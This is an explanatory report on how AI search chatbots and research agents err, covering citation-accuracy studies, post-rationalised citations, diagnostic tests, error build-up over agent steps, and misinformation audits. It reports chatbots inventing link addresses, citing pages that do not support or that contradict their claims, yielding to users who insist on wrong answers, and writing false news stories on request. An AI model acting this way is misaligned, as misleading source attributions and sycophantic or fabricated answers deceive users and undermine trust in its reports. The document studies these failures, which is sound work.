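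Early search chatbots often failed to identify the source of a passage. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a Tow Center test of eight search tools. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 linked to an error page in response to 154 of its 200 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies.

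Even when the tools identified an article correctly, their links could be poor. Grok 3 sometimes gave a made-up address, and other tools linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's page. The test has limits. Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, the researchers ran each query only once, some publishers had blocked the tools from their sites, and newer products have since replaced all the versions tested.

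A link that does not open may have worked once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) separated dead links from invented ones by looking up each address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Across ten models and research tools, mostly from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of the cited addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all cited addresses also had no archived copy and probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a few real pages may have been counted as invented.

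The two kinds of bad link point to different faults. OpenAI's deep research tool runs many searches and writes a long report. Its bad links were mostly dead, which suggests it found real pages through an old index. Google's equivalent had the highest share of invented addresses, 13.3%. Rao and colleagues suspect that such a system can combine parts of several retrieved addresses into a plausible new one, but they could not inspect its workings to confirm this.

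### Does the page support the statement?

Most links that chatbots cite now work, but a working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked the links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links opened and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the facts in the sentence citing it only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

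More searching made this worse. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The researchers think that models lose track of which fact came from which page as the material accumulates. But their method may exaggerate the problem. Their software applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own, so some links may have been checked against statements they weren't meant to support.

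Google's AI summaries did better in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study at Washington University in St. Louis. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced a summary. A language model split the summaries into single claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the summary cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims.

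| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| No cited page contained the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS |
| A cited page contradicted the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although the source described a loop around it without entering orbit |
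| The cited pages disagreed | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, although one source gave 2023 |

The Coachella claim is unsupported, and the link beside the Artemis claim is an unfaithful citation. About 42% of the summaries had support for every claim, and just under 3% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

The true rate could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, which many summaries cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches inflated the figure too, because the forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. On the other hand, a claim counted as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, even if the link nearest the claim led to a different page.

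In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a checkable citation (margin of error 45% to 69%), much less than the 94.8% of health claims that Xu and colleagues had found supported. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link. One summary told the parent of a child who had bumped their head to keep the child awake, an instruction that appeared on none of the cited pages. The questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation, whereas Xu and colleagues used short trending searches. The two teams also used different programs to judge support.

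*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced claims to the pages a chatbot cited and to search results it had retrieved but not cited. At least for ChatGPT, claims supported by neither were less likely to be true on average than the rest, and the researchers suspect that they came from model memory. Uncited results supported a substantial share of the other claims, so a reader who checks only the cited pages can wrongly conclude that a chatbot made something up.

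Unfaithful citations are a stronger warning sign that an answer is outdated. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 links attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of the 694 links attached to current answers. A reader who opened any of those 27 links could have found the correct information. The PayPal answer would have been harder to catch, because its link led to an old article.

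The presence of links is a poor guide to accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often the six chatbots they tested cited sources and how accurate they were, although with so few chatbots the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

### Did the page produce the statement?

A model can cite a page that supports its statement even if it didn't get the statement from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that knows the answer from training can write "Berlin" and then look for a page to cite. It may pick a page that names Berlin as the capital, and the citation then looks the same as if the model had used the page. It may also pick a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin".

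Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. They call all such citations unfaithful, even those that support the statement, whereas Walters and colleagues use "unfaithful" only when the page contradicts the statement.

Some systems are designed to post-rationalise. The model writes an answer without links, and a separate search then finds pages that match its sentences. Post-rationalisation can happen even if the model was given documents to write from, because the later search doesn't track which ones it used. In other systems, the model writes the answer and the links together, and a link may point to the source it actually used, but this isn't guaranteed.

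Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the latter kind, Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, copied a few words from its answer to the end of a passage it had not cited, and asked again. Command R+ then cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was relevant to the question, and 12% of the time when it was a random one. A model that cites the passage it used should not change its citation because of the added words.

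In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, which did not otherwise mention Ledger or the film.

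With the planted words, the model cited the passages in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Without them, it had never cited those passages for the same statements. The control also showed a flaw in one version of the original test, which planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. A model would normally keep citing such a passage anyway, so a high rate in that version is weak evidence that the planted words had any effect.

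Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers to search questions. None was measurably less likely to follow the planted words, and one was slightly more likely to. The reward for one model also depended on its search steps, but none of the rewards depended on citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the planting test. Once the words are in the passage, it contains part of the statement, so a model that cites it could be following its instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it does not directly show that the answer came from memory.

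*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) provides the kind of evidence that the readings of Qwen and Gemma lacked. The study used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B to identify internal components that cause the model to add or omit a citation. Those components relied heavily on whether the question and the document mentioned the same people or things, and much less on how the model had produced the answer. That would explain why a plot summary about the Joker could be cited for Heath Ledger. The study covered one small model with one document at a time, and it did not trace how the model produced the answer.

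Nobody outside Google knows yet how often its AI summaries add links after the text is written. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the links supported the statements. Summaries with no links scored about as well as the others on accuracy and completeness. This would be expected if Gemini, the model behind the summaries, wrote largely from what it learned in training and the system found matching pages afterwards. The pages could also have been out of date or at odds with medical consensus, in which case following them closely would not have made the summaries more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues say that telling these explanations apart would require asking Gemini the same questions with and without the retrieved pages.

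## How to find the step that failed

Someone with a single false answer to investigate can ask the chatbot the question again with and without the web pages, as Agnoli and colleagues suggested for Gemini. Several other tests also require no access to the system's internals. Each test rules out only some explanations.

### Save the reply and check its links

The first step is to save the exact question, the date and time, the product name and the full reply with its links. This record should also include any earlier messages, since the system may have drawn on them for its search query, and a copy of each cited page, because pages change.

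The next step is to split the reply into single statements that can each be true or false, because people who judge a whole reply at once often reward the wrong things. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators who mixed up criteria such as correctness and depth, and who favoured long replies with many references even when the references were poor. When three of them rated the same travel plan for relevance, one gave it the lowest score, one a middling score and one the highest.

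For each statement, open the linked page and check whether it contains the statement. Then check whether the page is true and current.

| What the cited page shows | Where the fault probably lies | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the statement, which was never true | The page, and the system's choice of it | Whether the search also returned a better page |
| It contains the statement, which is out of date | An old page, or an old copy of a page | Whether the model relied on the page or on memory |
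| It makes the statement about a different event, place, group or scope | The query, the ranking or the choice of page | Which of these went wrong |
| It contains the same pieces but connects them differently | Composing the answer | Whether the model saw the whole page or only a snippet |
| It contradicts the statement | Reading or citing | Whether the model opened the page |
| It does not cover the matter | Model memory, or a page the system read but did not cite | Which of the two supplied the statement |

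The last row also applies to statements with no link, a common fault that *Mind2Web 2* (2025) calls missing attribution.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing failed answers, uses a simpler division. It attributes an error to the search if the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, and otherwise to the reasoning or the format of the answer. An outsider can't apply this rule with confidence, because the cited pages may be only part of what the model retrieved.

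### Ask again with one thing changed

Each test should run in a new conversation, with any stored memory switched off, because a false answer can influence later replies. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four models passages containing the right answer to questions they had previously got wrong. When the user also insisted on the model's earlier wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nvidia's Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b, but by less than 4 for the other two. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points even without pressure from the user, when the conversation contained its own wrong answer stated as fact.

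The first step is to repeat the exact question, ideally ten times. If the false statement appears every time, that suggests a stable cause, such as a high-ranking page or the model's memory, while if it appears only sometimes, that suggests a step that varies between runs, such as the wording of the query or the choice of pages. A few repeats without the error are weak evidence that it won't recur, because an error that occurs in one run out of five has a 33% chance of not appearing in five repeats (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of not appearing in ten.

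The next step is to ask the question again neutrally, leaving out any name or claim that the original question took for granted. If the error disappears, the original wording contributed to it. That wording may have misdirected the search or led the model to agree with the user despite having the right page.

Asking the question again with search switched off can help locate the failure. If the model repeats the false statement, it may have come from memory the first time, although a page could also have supplied it. A correct answer suggests that retrieved text displaced what was in the model's memory. If the model gives no answer, the original statement probably came from the search or from a mistake in composing the reply. Models often answer news questions incorrectly without search, so a new error may be unrelated to the original one. Some products don't allow this test. For example,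 Oliveira and colleagues could not turn off browsing in Gemini.

The last test is to paste the text of a correct page into the conversation and ask the original question again. If the answer is still wrong, the error probably happened in reading or composing. If the answer is now correct, the model probably never received that text the first time, or received it alongside something misleading. The test doesn't show whether the search missed the page or the model failed to open it.

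Pagadala and colleagues separated those two possibilities by controlling the search results. They ran two search agents, models that search repeatedly before answering, on about 25 questions each. In some runs they put a page with the answer first in the initial results, and in others they put the decisive passage in the prompt.

| Measure | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that opened a decisive page, with normal results | 8–19% | 24–32% |
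| Runs that opened one, with a correct page ranked first | 38–46% | 36–40% |
| Gain in accuracy from ranking the page first | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gain in accuracy from supplying the passage | 26 points | 57 points |

The ranges cover runs with and without a wrong answer earlier in the conversation, and Nemotron's 10-point gain could be due to chance. Even with a correct page at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive page in fewer than half of the runs, so someone who blamed the search engine because an error disappeared after they pasted in the page would often have been wrong. When Nemotron had the passage, it still returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs because it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds.

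Outsiders can't rearrange a product's search results, but they can do something roughly equivalent by giving the chatbot the page's address instead of its text. If the chatbot answers correctly from the text but not from the address, the system probably failed to open the page, perhaps because the site blocked it, or failed to extract the relevant part.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks in October 2026, "How many jobs has Paul Lindqvist cut at Tarnwick Foods this year?" Tarnwick is an invented company, and Ruth Adeyemi has run it since March. The chatbot replies that chief executive Paul Lindqvist announced 400 job cuts at the Eddlebury plant in May, and links to a company profile and a local newspaper report.

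The reply contains three statements: who runs the company, that it announced job cuts at Eddlebury in May, and how many jobs it will cut. The first is outdated because the profile that names Lindqvist dates from 2023, and the newspaper doesn't name the chief executive. The second is true. The third is a conflation, because the newspaper reports that 140 of the plant's 400 workers will lose their jobs, and the chatbot gave the size of the workforce as the number of cuts.

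The user then runs each of the other tests ten times. When asked neutrally who heads Tarnwick and how many jobs it has cut, the model gets the name right but the number still wrong, so the original wording affected only the name. The model also gives the right name when it has the right pages, even though the question still mentions Lindqvist, so it doesn't simply defer to the user. The most likely explanation is that a query containing "Paul Lindqvist" returned the old profile and no page about Adeyemi.

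The wrong number has a different cause. It appears in only some of the runs, and in none of the ten where the model had the full newspaper report. If the report had made no difference, the chance of ten correct figures in a row would have been about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). An ordinary web search shows a snippet of the report that mentions job cuts and a plant employing 400, but not the figure of 140. The model probably answered from a snippet like this whenever it didn't open the page.

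| Test | Chief executive | Jobs cut | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the links | Lindqvist, in a 2023 profile | 140 out of 400 | An outdated answer and a conflation |
| Repeat the question | Lindqvist 10 times | 400 four times, 140 six times | The name has a stable cause; the number depends on something that varies |
| Ask neutrally | Adeyemi 10 times | 400 five times, 140 five times | The false premise affected only the name |
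| Switch search off | Lindqvist 10 times | No figure | Memory could have supplied the name, but probably not the number |
| Supply both correct pages | Adeyemi 10 times | 140 ten times | The model reads the pages correctly when it has them |
| Overall | Probably a misdirected search | Probably an unopened page | The query and the list of opened pages would confirm or refute both |

### How errors build up over many steps

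If each step is right 95% of the time and faults are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is 0.95ⁿ, or about 81% for four steps and 36% for twenty. Research agents often take more than twenty steps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiroThinker, an open-weight research model, averaged 42 steps per question on a test called GAIA. By the same formula, the chance that all 42 steps are right would be about 12%.

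MiroThinker answered 63% of the GAIA questions correctly, even though about 72% of its steps had a technical fault, such as using the search tool when it should have opened a page. Most of these faults slowed it down but did not determine the answer. The formula predicts the share of runs without faults, which can be far lower than the share with correct answers.

Faults also come in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step labels for about 2,400 runs by agents that write software or operate computers. A software agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer-use agents, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

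The software figures allow a rough recalculation. The chance of a correct step after a wrong one is 59.6%, so in the long run the share of wrong steps is

0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the 5% in the first example, but the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is now 0.97²⁰, or about 54% instead of 36%. Because the faults cluster, more runs have none, and the runs with faults tend to have several.

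One mistake doesn't necessarily cause the next. An agent will make many mistakes on a task that is too hard for it, even if they are unconnected. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports that on 40 research tasks, when one step failed, the next also failed 91% to 100% of the time. But the models' average scores on the first two steps were only about 3% to 12%, so most steps would have failed anyway.

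### Whether later steps correct the mistake

Planting a fault gives clearer evidence because the researchers know where it began. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, let an agent start on a question that needed several searches, changed one fact in the documents it had just retrieved, and let it continue. The agent still reached the right answer in 71% of runs when they changed a fact at the first search, 70% at the second and 27% at the third. The agent probably had little opportunity to correct a fault introduced at the third search. Only 10% to 17% of the answers repeated the altered fact, and the other failures took different forms.

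These rates may overstate how often agents would recover on the web. Pothuru and colleagues altered only the agent's copy of the document, so another search could bring up the true version. When the web page itself is false, finding it again does not correct the error. *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) points out that a correction can also come too late, since replacing a wrong fact does not undo conclusions the agent has already drawn from it.

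Recovery depends heavily on whether anything alerts the agent to its mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' study, agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of runs overall. Software agents solved the task 72% of the time and computer-use agents 19%, a gap the researchers attribute to feedback. A software agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong. Web research rarely provides such a warning, because a search for the wrong person can return a full page of plausible results.

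### Where errors enter long research runs

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into stretches with a single purpose, and experts marked the stretches that contained a harmful error. The experts marked only 2.9% of the stretches spent retrieving information, compared with 60.5% of those spent deciding on an answer and 51.8% of those spent writing it up. Of the failed runs, 97.3% contained at least one marked error, but so did 36.9% of the successful ones.

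Suzgun and colleagues instead traced most errors on news questions to retrieval, but much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies labeled errors. Wang and colleagues did not count a fruitless search as an error, but they did count answering without the missing evidence. A failed search followed by a guess could therefore be a retrieval error in Suzgun's study and a decision error in Wang's. The tasks also differed, since most of the news questions asked for a single detail.

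The visible mistake often comes well after the first one. In one run, an agent trying to identify a snooker match settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking it against all the clues. Six stretches later, it used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. Correcting that mix-up alone would not have led the agent to the right match.

The weakest step also varies with the model and the task. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures of two search agents on two sets of 100 questions, BrowseComp and XBench. Some runs had more than one fault.

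| Fault | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, XBench | GPT-5-mini, XBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Relying on snippets | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Stopping too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Ignoring evidence already found | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Pursuing irrelevant leads | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No fault | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |

Better queries would have helped both agents on BrowseComp, but on XBench GPT-5-mini mostly needed to keep searching. Among agents that write long reports, one drifted from its instructions in 51 of 100 reports, and another included unsupported material in 80 of 100.

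### What an outsider cannot see

Commercial chatbots usually hide some of the evidence needed to be sure which step failed. An outsider may not know what queries the system wrote or which pages it read but didn't cite. Search indexes also change, so a test run a week later may draw on different pages. If the error is gone by then, the reason could be a changed index, an updated model or a corrected page.

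Pagadala and colleagues list what organisations should record when they run their own search agents. Applied to a public chatbot, those records would settle most of the questions that outside tests leave open:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The queries, if any | Whether the system searched, and whether the query already contained the mistake |
| The ranked results | Whether the search found a correct page |
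| The pages opened, and which version | Whether the model relied on a snippet or an old copy |
| The exact text given to the model | Whether the necessary sentence reached it |
| The reason the run stopped | Whether the agent chose to answer or ran out of searches |

A short log is sometimes enough to find the step that failed. Lee and colleagues published a run in which a model had to name the political office that two successive occupants of a Scottish castle had held. The model wrote that none of the retrieved information directly answered the question, then answered "Earl of Lauderdale", which is a title and not an office. The log shows that the search fell short and that the model answered anyway. No such log is public for Schaake's case.

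Longer logs are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in software and computer-use runs, and even the best found it in fewer than a third. Lee and colleagues had a small model review flawed search runs in a fresh context, and it marked 73.2% of them as incomplete. This is easier than finding the first mistake. The test also contained only flawed runs, so it didn't measure how often the model would wrongly flag a sound one.

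Knowing the correct answer isn't enough to find the failed step either. In one run, an agent had to name East Timor's president. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the documents from its second search, and the agent answered that the name was not provided. Only one of five diagnostic methods correctly blamed the second search. Two blamed the first search, one the third, and one the final answer. The successful method restored the original documents for one search at a time, left the others unchanged, and checked whether the answer became correct. A close variant, which let the agent search again after each repair, blamed the first search.

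## How often it happens, and why the counts differ

Published failure rates for chatbots range from about 7% to 90%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

### Four audits side by side

NewsGuard has the longest series of counts. Since July 2024, at first every month and later every quarter, its analysts have picked ten false claims spreading online and asked the leading chatbots about each one in three ways, which gives 30 replies per chatbot. *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a reply as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) puts the share of such replies at 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts it at more than 28% in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same eleven chatbots again in May 2026, but its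 public page gives no rate, and readers must submit their details to download the report.

In a July 2026 test, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) two questions about each of 15 false narratives. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the falsehoods. They failed to challenge the narrative at all in 12 of 180 replies, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

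The other two audits did not start from false claims. In May 2026 Forum AI published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 questions on subjects from foreign affairs to everyday shopping. About 30% of the replies had at least one factual error, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters), used news questions that audiences had really asked. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked the answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

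| Audit | Questions | Replies | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | 30 questions from audiences | 2,709 from 4 chatbots | A significant problem with accuracy, sources, context or opinion | 45% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 false claims, 3 questions each | 300 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 3 questions each | 330 from 11 chatbots | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
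| Forum AI, May 2026 | 3,136 questions on many subjects | 12,542 from 4 chatbots | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false narratives, 2 questions each | 180 from 6 chatbots | No challenge to the narrative | 7% |

The broadcasters do not appear to have repeated their study. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures to argue for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

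### Whether refusals count

Chatbots used to decline many questions about the news. In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, 31% of replies neither repeated nor refuted the false claim in question, with responses such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question." A year later, no replies did this. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to pages with false claims.

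The headline doubling from 18% to 35% therefore mixes two changes, since the chatbots answered more questions and also got a larger share of their answers wrong. Leaving out the refusals isolates the second change:

August 2024: 18 / (100 − 31) ≈ 26%

August 2025: 35 / (100 − 0) = 35%

Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose by about a third from 26% in 2024. If the 2024 chatbots declined the questions they were most likely to get wrong, the 26% is lower than it would have been had they answered every question.

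Counting refusals as failures reverses the trend. NewsGuard (2025) also reports this broader rate in its press release, and it fell from 49% to 35%. The rate among answered questions is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer they already have. Because refusals don't mislead anyone, the headline rate is a more relevant measure of how much misinformation reaches users.

An earlier NewsGuard audit, on Russian disinformation, treated refusals as harmless. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* gives the counts for its 570 replies: 152 repeated the false claim, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 were refusals and 245 were debunks. Those replies support at least four failure rates:

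| Rule | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only plain repeats | 152 / 570 | 27% |
| Add repeats with a disclaimer | 181 / 570 | 32% |
| Also leave refusals out of the total | 181 / 426 | 42% |
| Count refusals as failures | 325 / 570 | 57% |

Refusals hardly affect the broadcasters' results. EBU and BBC left them out, but only 17 of 3,113 questions met with one.

### Ten claims at a time

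NewsGuard's two August audits are striking when compared, but audits from other months show a different pattern. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts from the first monthly audit, in July 2024. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, cover June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked it | False share of answered questions |
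|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between July 2024 and July 2025, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims fell from 30% to 20%, and among the questions they answered, it halved. Comparing those two months would suggest that chatbots were getting much better.

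The rate then jumped by 15 percentage points in one month. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots in July and ten in August, but that can't explain the jump. Even if the missing chatbot had repeated no false claims in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. Companies may have changed their products between the two audits, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes they often do. The claims also change, and some are much harder than others. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a single one that fooled every chatbot in all three versions would add ten percentage points to the rate.

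The hardest claim for the chatbots in June 2025 was that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. Six of the eleven chatbots repeated it in answer to one of NewsGuard's questions. Cargolux, the airline whose flights appeared in the data, denied the claim, and the tracking website Flightradar24 confirmed that no Cargolux planes had entered Iranian airspace. By then two established news outlets, Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's news.com.au, had carried the story, so a chatbot that trusted only reputable outlets could still have repeated it.

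NewsGuard asks chatbots about claims in the month they are spreading, when there is often little reliable coverage. It expects anyone who repeats an audit weeks later to get different results, partly because chatbots will by then have debunks to cite. But published corrections don't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims.

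NewsGuard's audits test chatbots only on false claims, and the NPR test uses only false narratives. A chatbot that rejected everything it was asked about would get a perfect score on both. Neither test can detect a chatbot rejecting a true claim, as Perplexity did when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro. Adding an equal number of surprising but true claims would expose such mistakes.

NewsGuard has a stake in the results of its tests because it sells its debunkings to the AI companies whose models it tests and runs a news chatbot of its own. On the page promoting this chatbot, NewsGuard says the leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time", the highest monthly rate in the table above. However, its method is public, and it offers researchers fresh claims and prompts so they can test the chatbots themselves.

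### How the question is worded

*Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports on a NewsGuard test of Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, using ten false claims about the war in Iran. The results were very different for the neutral, leading and malign versions of a question. A malign prompt might ask the chatbot to write up the claim as breaking news.

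| Kind of question | False replies in English | False replies in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Malign | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 15 of 30 (50%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

The headline rate of 50% is five times the rate for neutral questions. It includes malign prompts, such as requests for a fake news story. These measure protection against misuse, since someone who asks for a fake story isn't misled when the chatbot writes one. Without these prompts, Le Chat's rate in English would be 35%.

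NewsGuard says it uses all three kinds of question because real users include people with fixed beliefs and people who spread propaganda. That is a good reason to test each kind, but averaging the results assumes that a third of users are propagandists. NPR used only neutral and leading questions, which probably lowered its failure rate.

In *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, another NewsGuard audit, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) report that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when asked in the voice of typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time it did so. Claude's rate was 10% in the general audit of August 2025, which included malign prompts. The two audits used different claims, so the figures don't show that Claude got worse.

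The failure rate can also depend on the language of the question. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures.

The broadcasters' questions came from real audiences, but each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster DW. Few people write questions this way, and the instruction may have caused some of the sourcing problems by leading chatbots to credit a broadcaster that had little on the subject. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical Radio France segment and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in its answer.

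Subject matter made a large difference even within these 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers on how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant problem. The figure was 47% for how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed, a count that kept changing, and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

### What counts as a failure

Many replies are partly right. NPR checked whether each reply gave an accurate answer or challenged the premise at the start, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the correct conclusion. NPR classed replies that met all three criteria as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, which expressed doubt late in the reply, was muddled.

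About a quarter of the 180 replies, or roughly 45, were not debunks. If the only complete failures were the 12 that left the narrative unchallenged, the other 33 or so were muddled. The failure rate is therefore 7% or about 25%, depending on whether muddled replies count as failures. NewsGuard's audits count a repeated claim as misinformation even if it comes with a warning. Under that rule, the NPR result could come close to the 28% that NewsGuard found in January, so much of the apparent gap between the two may come from different definitions of failure.

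Forum AI reported the highest figure, finding flaws in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections. An answer counted as flawed if it had a factual error, showed a clear partisan lean, or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to The Star, nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so about 54% failed only on lean or choice of source. Forum AI graded the answers with an AI model it built with help from experts. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

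The broadcasters' 45% also covers several kinds of problem. Journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers and with accuracy in 20%, and some answers had both. Including minor problems raises the total to 81%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots, and without it the overall rate would be about 34%.

Some audits count the kinds of sources chatbots cite, not the false statements they make. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit from September in which 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited a partisan website made to look like local news. Only one answer identified the site as partisan. That is a serious failure to inform the reader, but the answers could still be accurate, because a partisan site can report a candidate's name or a polling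 date correctly.

The rate also depends on whether a study counts individual claims or whole answers. In the Washington University study of Google's AI summaries, the cited pages failed to support 11% of claims, but 58% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim. A long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one. This may partly explain Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

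### What thirty replies can show

NewsGuard named individual chatbots for the first time in its August 2025 audit. The Decoder lists Claude at 10%, Gemini at 16.67%, Perplexity at 46.67% and Inflection's Pi at 56.67%. Each chatbot gave only 30 replies, so the decimals overstate the test's precision. Claude's 10% is three replies and Gemini's 16.67% is five.

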